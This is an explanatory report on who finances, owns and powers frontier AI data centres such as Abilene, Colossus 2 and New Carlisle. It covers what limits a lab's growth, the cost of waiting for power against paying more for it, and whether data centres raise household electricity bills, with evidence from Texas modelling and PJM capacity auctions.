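# Who pays for frontier AI's data centres and power, and how that shapes what labs do

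## How an AI data centre is owned, powered and paid for

An AI data centre is a building, or group of neighbouring buildings, that houses chips designed for training and running AI models, along with the equipment to power and cool them. The heaviest users are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). The power demand of their newest sites is measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares demand on that scale to the peak load of a mid-sized city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction using satellite images and permit filings, ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee,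 as the largest known site, at 1,246 MW.

A site like that costs tens of billions of dollars, and the lab whose models run there seldom provides all the money. Cloud companies, developers, banks and electric utilities each finance part of it and expect others to repay them over many years. Taxpayers and the utility's other customers, known as ratepayers, can also bear some of the cost, even though they had no part in the deal.

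### Following a dollar through Abilene

Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, has its first site at Abilene, Texas. OpenAI pays Oracle, a cloud company, to use the chips there and does not own them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the chips as Nvidia B200s and B300s. Part of what OpenAI pays Oracle therefore goes to recover what Oracle paid Nvidia.

Another part is rent. Oracle has taken the site on a 15-year lease, according to the commentator M.G. Siegler. The landlord is a joint venture of the site's developer Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Crusoe (2025) put the size of the venture at $15 billion. Much of that is debt. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*, 2025), then led the consortium that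 lent $7.1 billion for the second (CommercialSearch, *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*). Some of Oracle's rent therefore goes to the banks as interest.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole site at $31.2 billion, about twice the size of the joint venture. Chips probably account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, of which about $30 billion is computing hardware.

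Before the first phase was running, Kirkland & Ellis described it as fully leased long term to a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". Lenders to the joint venture were relying mainly on that tenant's promise to pay rent, and only indirectly on OpenAI's ability to pay the tenant.

The last part of the dollar buys electricity. The campus has a grid connection and roughly 360 MW of permitted on-site gas turbines, which Xie and colleagues describe as generation that the developer procured. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation because the plant sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter. OpenAI presumably pays for all this power through the price of its computing, not through a separate electricity bill.

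Plans can change at any point in the chain. In March 2026, PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Oracle and OpenAI had shelved plans to use an 800 MW expansion at Abilene after negotiations over financing and a change in OpenAI's needs. The owners still planned to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to 2 GW. A developer in that position has to find another tenant. A utility that has built a substation for a customer who then withdraws has a harder problem, because it can't move the substation to where another customer needs it.

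### Three kinds of owner

At Abilene, a specialised developer builds the site and leases it out. Elsewhere, the lab owns the site itself or a hyperscaler does. Hyperscalers are companies that build and run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The table compares Abilene with one current example of each of these other arrangements, using figures from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Colossus 2*. The Memphis figures date from August 2026, before the site reached its present size.

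| | Colossus 2, Tennessee | New Carlisle, Indiana | Abilene, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of owner | Frontier lab | Hyperscaler | Developer |
| Owner of the buildings | SpaceXAI | Amazon | Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Owner of the chips | SpaceXAI | Amazon | Oracle |
| Users | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Power for computing equipment | 946 MW | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
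| Estimated capital cost | $35.8 billion | $39.3 billion | $31.2 billion |

Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus and fills it with Trainium2 chips of its own design, so fewer companies share Anthropic's payments.

SpaceXAI trains its Grok models at Colossus 2 and also acts as a landlord, letting Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use the site. Anthropic has also taken all the computing capacity of the older Colossus 1, according to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*. Anthropic is therefore Amazon's customer in Indiana and a competitor's customer in Tennessee. The categories also overlap at Google and Meta, which are both frontier labs and hyperscalers.

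In most of these arrangements, the lab is not the utility's customer. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google were the technology companies that signed a settlement with Indiana Michigan Power (2025) on its terms for serving very large customers. Utility Dive mentioned Amazon's campus near New Carlisle as part of the building boom behind the deal. Anthropic was not among the parties that the utility named. In November 2025 a second Indiana utility, NIPSCO, asked regulators to approve a 15-year contract with Amazon Data Services (Yussman, 2026). The title of that case at the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) lists the buyer only as "Data Center Customer #1".

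Memphis is the exception because the lab there deals directly with a public body over power. Scientific American reported that the grid could not deliver enough power on SpaceXAI's timetable, so the company installed gas turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reports that the company has also asked the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, to supply Colossus 2 directly. In Indiana, by contrast, any deposit, penalty or condition in the power contract binds Amazon and affects Anthropic only through a higher price or a later opening date.

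### How customers pay for electricity

An electricity bill covers generating the power, carrying it over long distances at high voltage (transmission), and delivering it through local wires (distribution). A gigawatt campus usually connects straight to the transmission network and makes little use of the local wires, which is one reason large customers pay less per unit than households.

Investor-owned utilities, which are private companies with a local monopoly, sell most American power. A state commission decides how much each may collect. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, set out the rule:

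allowed revenue = (rate base × allowed rate of return) + operating expenses

The rate base is the value of the utility's plants, lines and substations, less depreciation. Operating expenses include fuel, maintenance and taxes. The commission then divides the total among customer classes and approves an electricity tariff for each, which sets out prices and terms.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power plant and the commission allows a return of 7%. In the first year customers owe $70 million for the return alone, on top of fuel and upkeep, and over the plant's life they also repay the $1 billion. The utility earns more by building more, so it has good reason to welcome a data centre. But it recovers the money from whoever its customers are in later years. If the data centre leaves early or never opens, the commission has to decide whether shareholders or the remaining customers bear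 the plant's unrecovered cost, which regulators call a stranded cost. A large customer that stays can lower other customers' bills by sharing fixed costs. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) suggests this happened from 2015 to 2024.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is an example of the regulated system. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, will build three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.26 GW and add up to 1.5 GW of solar power. Xie and colleagues report that the state commission approved the new resources and that Meta has agreed by contract to cover the revenue the utility needs to recover on them.

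In Texas, the mid-Atlantic states and several other regions, generators compete instead. A grid operator, the body that runs a region's transmission network and power markets, collects offers from power plants and calls on the cheapest first until supply meets demand. Every running plant receives the price offered by the last plant needed. If three plants offer power at $20, $35 and $60 per megawatt-hour, and a new data centre makes the third one necessary, the market price rises from $35 to $60 for everybody, even if no new power plant or line is built to serve it. But if an investor builds a plant that the market turns out not to need, the investor bears the loss rather than ratepayers.

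Some regions add a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. PJM, the largest American grid operator, runs one across 13 states, but Texas has none. Power lines remain a monopoly everywhere, so a household in a competitive region pays a market price for its power and a regulated price for delivery.

### Who decides what

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power (power sold for resale). Most of Texas falls outside its authority because the state runs a largely separate grid. State commissions control retail prices and, where utilities still own power plants, usually decide whether a utility may build another. *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026) counted 77 tariffs and service rules for very large customers, approved or pending,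 in 36 states by the end of March 2026.

Grid operators, which are not government agencies, run the markets and plan the regional network, mostly under rules that FERC has approved. Local governments control zoning and building permits, and often have a say over property tax. Watten and colleagues note that many cities and towns have imposed moratoriums on data centres.

A single deal can need approval from several of these bodies. Under NIPSCO's plan, an affiliate would own the new power plants and sell their output to NIPSCO, which would sell power to Amazon. The Indiana commission rules on the contract with Amazon, while the sale between the two affiliated companies also needs FERC's consent. The division of authority among these bodies is also changing. FERC has begun to consider how large customers connect to the transmission system, and in June 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether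 regional grid operators divide the cost of upgrades fairly (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). None of these bodies has a mandate over how a lab trains or releases its models.

### How much electricity data centres use

American data centres, including those that don't run AI, used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026). The report's central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh (9.5% to 15.3%).

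The Berkeley researchers work from shipments of chips and servers, while EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, works from construction projects. In *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's Blanford, Wilson and colleagues forecast that data centres will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9% to 17% of national electricity use. The large overlap between the two forecasts, despite their different methods, is some evidence that demand will rise, but weaker evidence of the exact level. EPRI also counts cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley researchers exclude.

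Estimates differ even for present use. The Energy Institute puts 2025 consumption at nearly 313 TWh, as McCarthy reported in *Data centers use more power in the US*, while S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts it at 366 TWh, rising to 728 TWh by 2030. Consumption cannot plausibly have jumped from 192 to 366 TWh in twelve months, so the sources must differ mostly in what they count and how. Combining one source's starting point with another's forecast will therefore give a badly wrong growth rate.

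The Berkeley estimate assumes that every custom AI chip shipped worldwide ends up in the United States, which would make the estimate too high. It also doesn't account for whether the grid can supply the power. Of the assumptions the researchers varied one at a time, the most important is how heavily the chips that serve users' requests are used and how much power they draw when idle. Higher values raise the 2030 figure to 782 TWh.

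Planners care about capacity as well as annual consumption, because they have to build for the peak. A consumption of 649 TWh a year is an average of about 74 GW. Data centres use only about half the connection capacity they ask for, so Smith and colleagues estimate that this would require 148 GW of grid connections. Utility Dive reported that the research firm BloombergNEF counted 47 GW of installed data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects 118 GW in 2030. However, outside estimates for 2030 differ by about 100 GW. Utilities have to order plants and lines years ahead based on such forecasts.

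National shares also understate the strain in the most affected places. Data centres already use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, and Blanford and colleagues project that this share will reach 39% to 57% by 2030.

### What divides the cost, and what depends on it

Who pays depends mostly on four arrangements. Special tariffs set what a data centre owes its utility, including when it uses less power than it reserved. The queue for grid connections determines how long a project waits, and the rules for connecting determine who pays for the new lines and substations. A developer can avoid some of that wait by paying for a private power plant, but people nearby are exposed to its noise and exhaust. Subsidies (tax breaks, public land and public credit) shift part of the cost to taxpayers.

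These arrangements affect the speed of AI development, because a lab cannot use chips until they are connected to power. They also affect how concentrated the industry becomes, because Amazon can make large deposits and fifteen-year commitments more easily than a young company can. And they may give governments and communities some leverage over safety, because public bodies can refuse or attach conditions to things a lab needs, although the applicant is often the lab's landlord or cloud provider.

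## What limits a lab: the price of power or the wait for it

Electricity can limit a lab by costing too much or arriving late. A site with 1 GW of computing equipment that draws 900 MW on average, including cooling, would use about 7.9 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. At $70 per MWh, that would cost about $550 million.

### A year at a one-gigawatt site

Estimates of what such a site costs to build vary a lot. The brokerage Bernstein put it at $35 billion, against $50–60 billion from Nvidia, which sells the chips, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* relays an estimate from the server maker Foxconn for sites with a newer generation of chips. In Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene each come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of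 computing power, though they probably agree so closely because Epoch AI costs them all in the same way. The example uses $38 billion and three further assumptions:

- Chips and other computing hardware account for $26 billion, and buildings and electrical equipment for $12 billion. These are the proportions in Epoch AI's general estimate for a gigawatt.
- The hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts fifteen.
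- Money costs 7% a year, whether the owner borrows it or could have invested it elsewhere.

The yearly cost of each part is then:

yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the cost of money and n is the lifetime in years. The hardware costs $6.3 billion a year and the buildings $1.3 billion. Electricity brings the total to about $8.2 billion. Epoch AI's more detailed model, which also counts maintenance, staff, land and taxes, gives $8.5 billion.

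If the price of power doubled to $140 per MWh, the total would rise by $550 million, or 6.7%. That price is plausible, since Foxconn's figure of $1.3 billion a year for electricity implies a similar one.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose the developer has finished the buildings and installed the chips, but the power comes a month late. Newer chips will make the installed ones obsolete at about the same date either way, so the owner loses a month of their five-year life, which costs about $530 million. The buildings will last just as long once they open, so the owner loses only a month's interest on them, $70 million. The total of $600 million is more than the site's electricity bill for a year.

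If the owner has not yet bought the chips, only the interest on the buildings remains, and the month costs $70 million.

Of the assumptions about the site itself, chip lifetime and capital cost matter most. Each row below changes one assumption and holds the rest fixed.

| Assumption | Yearly cost of hardware and buildings | Rise in total cost if power doubles in price | One month late, chips idle | One month late, chips not bought |
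|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $7.7 billion | 6.7% | $600 million | $70 million |
| Chips last three years | $11.2 billion | 4.7% | $900 million | $70 million |
| Chips last seven years | $6.1 billion | 8.2% | $470 million | $70 million |
| $35 billion per GW | $7.1 billion | 7.3% | $550 million | $60 million |
| $60 billion per GW | $12.1 billion | 4.4% | $940 million | $110 million |

In the base case, paying double for power over the chips' whole life costs $2.3 billion in today's money. Leaving the chips idle for just under four months costs the same, as does leaving the buildings empty for 32 months. An owner with a building full of chips should therefore accept doubled prices to get power four months sooner. An owner who hasn't ordered chips yet has much less reason to pay double, unless a month of computing is worth far more than it costs to supply.

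### Whether speed is worth more than cheap power

At 2026 prices, a month of computing seems to be worth far more than it costs. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100 MW site whose owner buys the chips later if the site is late. A year's delay reduced the value of an American site by $543 million, and a six-month delay reduced it by $353 million. Doubling the electricity price for the site's whole life reduced it by $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives reduced it by $338 million. On these figures, an owner should accept doubled electricity prices to open a year sooner, but not six months sooner. The results for delays shorter than a year are less reliable because the model discounts by whole years.

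Much of this depends on how valuable the researchers think a site is. They value it at about $10 billion, assuming that an hour on one of Nvidia's GB200 chips rents for $10 at first and that customers use 70% of the capacity. They also discount future income at about 6% a year, so receiving $10 billion a year late costs about $570 million, close to their estimate for the delay. If lower rents made the site worth $5 billion, the delay would cost about half as much while the doubled power bill would stay the same, so the price of power would matter more than the wait for it.

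Margins could become that thin for inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests), especially on older chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and that this could fall to tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips. The site's power costs $4.6 million a month at $70 per MWh, which is about 2% of $200 million but 23% of $20 million. A company that runs cheap, high-volume services on ageing chips therefore has good reason to look for cheap power.

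Labs' policy requests fit the view that speed matters more to them than the price of power. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) concentrates on faster permits, new transmission lines and quicker grid connections. Anthropic has also promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover the price increases they cause for consumers. If power is only about 7% of the cost of a site, the company can afford this. But the promise is also a way to calm local opposition, which also causes delays, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would pay for power alone.

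### What sets the pace in the United States

The largest sites have kept growing despite the difficulty of getting power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3 times a year. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips are doing more work per watt.

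The wait for power still seems to add about a year to a typical project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 20 American sites from Epoch AI's database and measured the time from the start of each project to the actual or planned opening of its first phase. Sites that relied mainly on their own power plants took 13 months on average, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. A data hall takes about as long to build either way, so most of the gap is probably time spent waiting for power. The sample may favour unusually fast projects, and it includes Colossus 1, where turbines ran before they had formal air permits. For future sites, the researchers assume 18 and 30 months, which is still a one-year gap.

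Construction time sets a minimum wait. Quartz (2026) cited an Epoch AI projection that Colossus 2 would take 12 months to reach a gigawatt, the fastest of five sites due to reach that size in 2026. Anthropic expected a site of that size to take up to two years, and warned of shortages of electricians and waits of about three years for transformers and circuit breakers from American factories. A site can't run without transformers, so a shortage of equipment often delays it just as a shortage of power would.

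Sources disagree about whether capital is the main bottleneck. The Information said it was, ahead of computing, when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to reach the opposite conclusion. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of that money depended on support from Google and the chip supplier Broadcom, so the case is better evidence about labs with rich partners than about the whole industry. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter even at the hyperscalers, taking Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together.

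A company that struggles to borrow may sensibly choose a slower site with cheaper power, because the delay also postpones a hardware order of $26 billion per gigawatt.

Chip production limits how much computing the world can add in a year, but a single lab can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. It has room to do so because, Epoch AI estimates, most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI. For a well-funded American lab with chips on order, the most likely limit for now is therefore the wait for power.

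### China has the power but not the chips

China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They think China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Anthropic noted that China added over 400 GW of power to its grid that year, while the United States added several dozen.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site's capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14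 times that capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's operating computing equipment can draw 170 MW, roughly a seventh of the figure for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 also gets about twice as much computing out of each megawatt. More electricity would help Huawei run its less efficient chips, but it wouldn't increase the supply of them.

The shortage goes well beyond Horinger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to Huawei's smaller supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported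 that Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make.

*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If so, Chinese companies can build larger sites than Horinger. But if Z.ai's chips are about as efficient as Horinger's, a full gigawatt of them would still have less than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A lab that is waiting for chips gains little from an earlier grid connection.

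### How labs respond to delay

Many developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, which usually costs more than buying it from the grid. A lab can also rent a site that already has power, even from a competitor. Parekh, in *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints Throttling Growth*, links Anthropic's use of SpaceXAI's Colossus to a shortage of computing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that rapid growth was sharply increasing the company's need for capacity. SpaceXAI also benefits from the deal, because chips lose value every month whether or not anyone uses them.

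Anthropic also works with several developers. Each brings a site with access to power, so the projects can advance in parallel. Epoch AI describes five sites of 168 to 430 MW each that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack starts paying rent only as the developer TeraWulf delivers each building. If a building is late, TeraWulf therefore bears the interest, and Anthropic has to wait to use it. Lenders are also releasing the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, which reduces the risk of paying for chips long before they can run.

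Smaller sites are less useful for training if the whole run has to happen in one place. In 2025 Anthropic expected to need a single 5 GW site for a training run in 2028. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how to split a run between data centres. At each step of training, a model processes a large batch of data to work out how to adjust its parameters. Each data centre can process part of the batch, combine its results with the others' over a network, and make the same adjustment. The run can then draw on several grid connections, but the next step can't start until the sites have exchanged their results.

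Building abroad is a slower remedy and carries its own risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI plans a Stargate campus, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The Emirates therefore rank first of the ten countries in their model. But the ranking leaves out the war with Iran, whose military has threatened the Stargate site. In their scenario for a prolonged war, the Emirates fall to sixth. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the November elections to push developers in the United States towards less advantageous places and longer waits for electricity.

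When none of this provides enough capacity, labs ration what they have. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes labs limiting heavy use on flat-rate subscriptions and sending simple questions to models that need less computing. Subscribers then bear part of the cost of the delay, because they get less use, or a weaker model, for the same monthly fee.

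## Do data centres raise other people's electricity bills?

A data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, because it brings a utility both new costs and new revenue. Studies in the United States have found both effects, but they covered different periods and kinds of electricity market. People who say that households are paying for data centres also don't always mean the same thing.

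### What counts as cost shifting

Cost shifting means making one group of customers pay costs that another group caused. For example, if a utility builds a $100 million substation that only a data centre needs, and the state commission spreads the cost over all customers, households pay for part of the substation.

When scarcity raises the market price of electricity, every buyer pays more, including the data centre. The extra money goes to the owners of power plants, many of which cost no more to run than before. Households are worse off, but no regulator has assigned them someone else's costs, and making the data centre pay for its own substation wouldn't help them.

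A discount for a large customer doesn't necessarily shift costs to other customers either, since a gigawatt campus makes little use of local wires. The discount shifts costs only if the campus pays less than the costs it adds.

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1,000 million and sells 10 million MWh. A data centre then buys another 5 million MWh, and all customers pay the same average price.

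| | Yearly cost | Sales | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 million | 10 million MWh | $100 |
| Data centre adds $300 million of cost | $1,300 million | 15 million MWh | $87 |
| Data centre adds $800 million of cost | $1,800 million | 15 million MWh | $120 |
| It adds $800 million, then leaves, and the costs remain | $1,800 million | 10 million MWh | $180 |

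The average price falls if the data centre adds less than $500 million in costs, or $100 for each MWh it buys. If it adds $800 million, it pays $600 million at the new average price, and other customers pay the other $200 million. To keep their bills from rising, the utility would have to charge the data centre $160 per MWh.

If the data centre adds only $300 million to the utility's costs, the utility can offer it a discount without shifting costs to other customers. At $70 per MWh, the data centre would pay $350 million and everybody else's price would fall to $95. At $50, it would pay $250 million, less than it costs to serve, and everybody else's price would rise to $105. To judge whether a discount is fair, a regulator therefore has to compare the discounted price with the cost of serving the data centre ($60 per MWh here), not with what households pay.

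The last row of the table shows a stranded cost, which can also arise if a customer stays but uses less power than planned. The row assumes that all $800 million of costs remain after the customer leaves. If $300 million of that were for fuel the utility no longer needed, the price would be $150. It would be lower still if the utility found another buyer or the commission made shareholders absorb part of the loss. Even the cheap data centre poses a risk, because the price would rise from $87 to $130 if it left and its $300 million of costs remained. Many utilities now try to prevent such increases with large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very large customers.

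In a competitive market, scarcity would add to these amounts. If the data centre raised the market price by $10 per MWh, the existing customers would pay an extra $100 million a year for their 10 million MWh, even if the data centre paid for every wire it needed.

### Evidence from 2015 to 2024

Watten and colleagues estimated how data centres affected residential electricity prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Comparing states could mislead, because developers choose where to build. If they prefer states where they expect power to stay cheap, data centres will seem to lower prices even if they have no effect.

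The researchers therefore needed an instrument, something that affects where developers build but has no other connection to electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to run along those highways, and data centres need fibre. Highways also attract people and businesses, so the researchers controlled for each state's population and economic output. They compared states within 16 regions, using only the differences in data-centre capacity that the highway plan predicts.

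They found that a 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, which they calculate lowered that customer's rates by 6%. That calculation uses their estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and would imply a fall of about 3%.

The highway plan is a weak instrument. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts data-centre capacity, is 7.9 in the main analysis, below the usual threshold of 10, although it is 21.6 for 2019 to 2024. Because a weak instrument can make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, the researchers also used a test that remains valid with weak instruments. According to that test, doubling data-centre capacity lowers prices by 1.4% to 12.1%.

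The test doesn't help if the highways affected electricity prices in another way, such as by influencing where heavy industry settled and what kind of grid utilities built for it. And because the 1947 plan never changes, the researchers had to compare each state with its own past without using the plan as an instrument. In that comparison, doubling capacity lowered prices by only 0.3%. An analysis of year-to-year changes found no effect, which the researchers take as a sign that savings need time to appear. The study is good evidence that data centres didn't raise residential prices on average in those years, but weaker evidence that they lowered prices by much.

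The proposed explanation is the same as in the $87 case above. Watten and colleagues note that wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2014 to 2016, while retail customers there paid more than 10 cents. Much of the difference pays for plants and wires that cost the same however much power customers use, so a new customer can take over part of that cost. This can hold even when serving the new customer requires a new gas plant. The researchers estimate that, even after a 60% rise in construction costs, the fixed cost of the extra capacity is less than 4 cents per kWh, so fuel and plant together still cost less than the average retail price.

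They warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect. Gas turbines and transformers are scarce, import duties have made solar panels more expensive, and federal approvals for wind and solar projects have stalled. They also acknowledge that a large jump in demand can raise the price that every existing plant receives in a competitive market. Their data end in 2024, shortly before customers in PJM began paying much higher capacity prices.

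Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, which gets much of its funding from utilities, and utilities earn more when demand grows. That is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the study. The price data they would need are public, but the data-centre records come from a commercial database.

### A model of Texas in 2030

Texas has a competitive wholesale market, and developers there have announced projects that would greatly increase demand. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if all 371 projects on their list, with a combined capacity of 38.9 GW, were running by 2030.

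The researchers placed each project at its reported location on a simplified map of the Texas grid and calculated the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines that could serve it. They then compared wholesale prices with and without the data centres, using demand and weather from May to October in each of five past years. They used a second, more detailed model of an artificial grid to find which lines and transformers would overload. They divided the cost of reinforcing the network among customers according to how much power each uses when total demand peaks.

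With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, which added 1.12 cents per kWh to a household's costs. Reinforcing the network cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year, and added another 0.52 cents. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the total increase of 1.64 cents per kWh. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more a month.

In this calculation, data centres already pay about $820 million a year towards the reinforcement. If they paid none of it, the increase for households would be 1.87 cents. If they paid all of it, households would still pay an extra 1.12 cents for wholesale power. Dividing the cost of new lines fairly would therefore remove less than a third of the increase households now face.

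The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five weather years, and falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants next to the data centres. Under a scarcity-pricing rule closer to the one Texas uses, the wholesale part alone is between 0.81 and 2.89 cents. Many of the 371 projects may never open, but even a quarter of the planned demand produces a wholesale increase of 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

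Zhou and colleagues say that their figures aren't forecasts of actual bills. Their model covers only the summer half of the year, assumes that planners know future demand and weather perfectly, and supplies every data centre from the grid, although some will have their own power plants. The 1.64 cents also seems to leave out the main benefit that Watten and colleagues describe, which is the saving to households when data centres take over part of the cost of the existing network.

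### How PJM's capacity auctions work

In PJM's region, prices have already risen. Its capacity market is meant to keep enough power plants open and to encourage investors to build more. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explain how it sets a price:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand of the year in question. Utilities tell it which large new customers they expect, and most of the forecast data-centre demand enters the calculation this way.
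2. PJM adds a reserve in case demand is higher than expected or plants fail. It simulates 40,300 years of weather and breakdowns to find the reserve at which it would have to cut customers off on only one day in ten years. For 2028/29, it aimed for 20% more capacity than peak demand.
3. PJM counts each kind of plant according to how much it helps when power is short. For 2027/28, it counted a 100 MW battery that can run for eight hours as 70 MW.
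4. PJM draws a demand curve, which says how much it will pay for each quantity of capacity. It pays the highest price if supply is 99% of the requirement or less, half that price at 101.5%, and nothing at 106%.
5. Owners of power plants say what they would accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers first until they meet the curve. Every plant it accepts receives the same price for one year.
6. The utilities and retailers that supply customers pay for the capacity and pass on the cost.

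The demand curve is steep. The price falls from its maximum to zero over a range equal to only 7% of the requirement, or about 11 GW. A change in the forecast that is small relative to the system can therefore change the price greatly.

The price rose from $28.92 per MW-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. For a household that needs 2 kW of capacity, this means an increase from $21 to $197 a year. The table combines PJM's results with estimates from its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics.

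| Year beginning in June | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Data-centre demand in the forecast | Cost attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7.9 GW | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 12.0 GW | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17.1 GW | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21.5 GW | $6.3 billion |

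Customers don't pay all of these totals. Some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts with them, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). A utility with its own plants both pays and receives the auction price, so the increase largely cancels out. New Jersey's suppliers buy nearly all their capacity at auction, so customers there didn't have this protection. Their average bills rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

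So far, higher prices have brought in few new plants. The auction for 2028/29 secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, equipment shortages, uncertainty about future demand, and an auction that guarantees a price for only one year. They cite estimates that the cost of building a gas plant has risen from $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to as much as $3,000. PJM is now planning an emergency purchase of new supply outside the normal auctions.

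Most of the extra money has therefore gone to plants that already existed. Keeping an efficient gas plant open cost its owner about $149 per MW-day in 2025, according to market monitor figures that Lahvis and colleagues quote. The capacity payment alone was $269.92 per MW-day, about $121 more than that cost.

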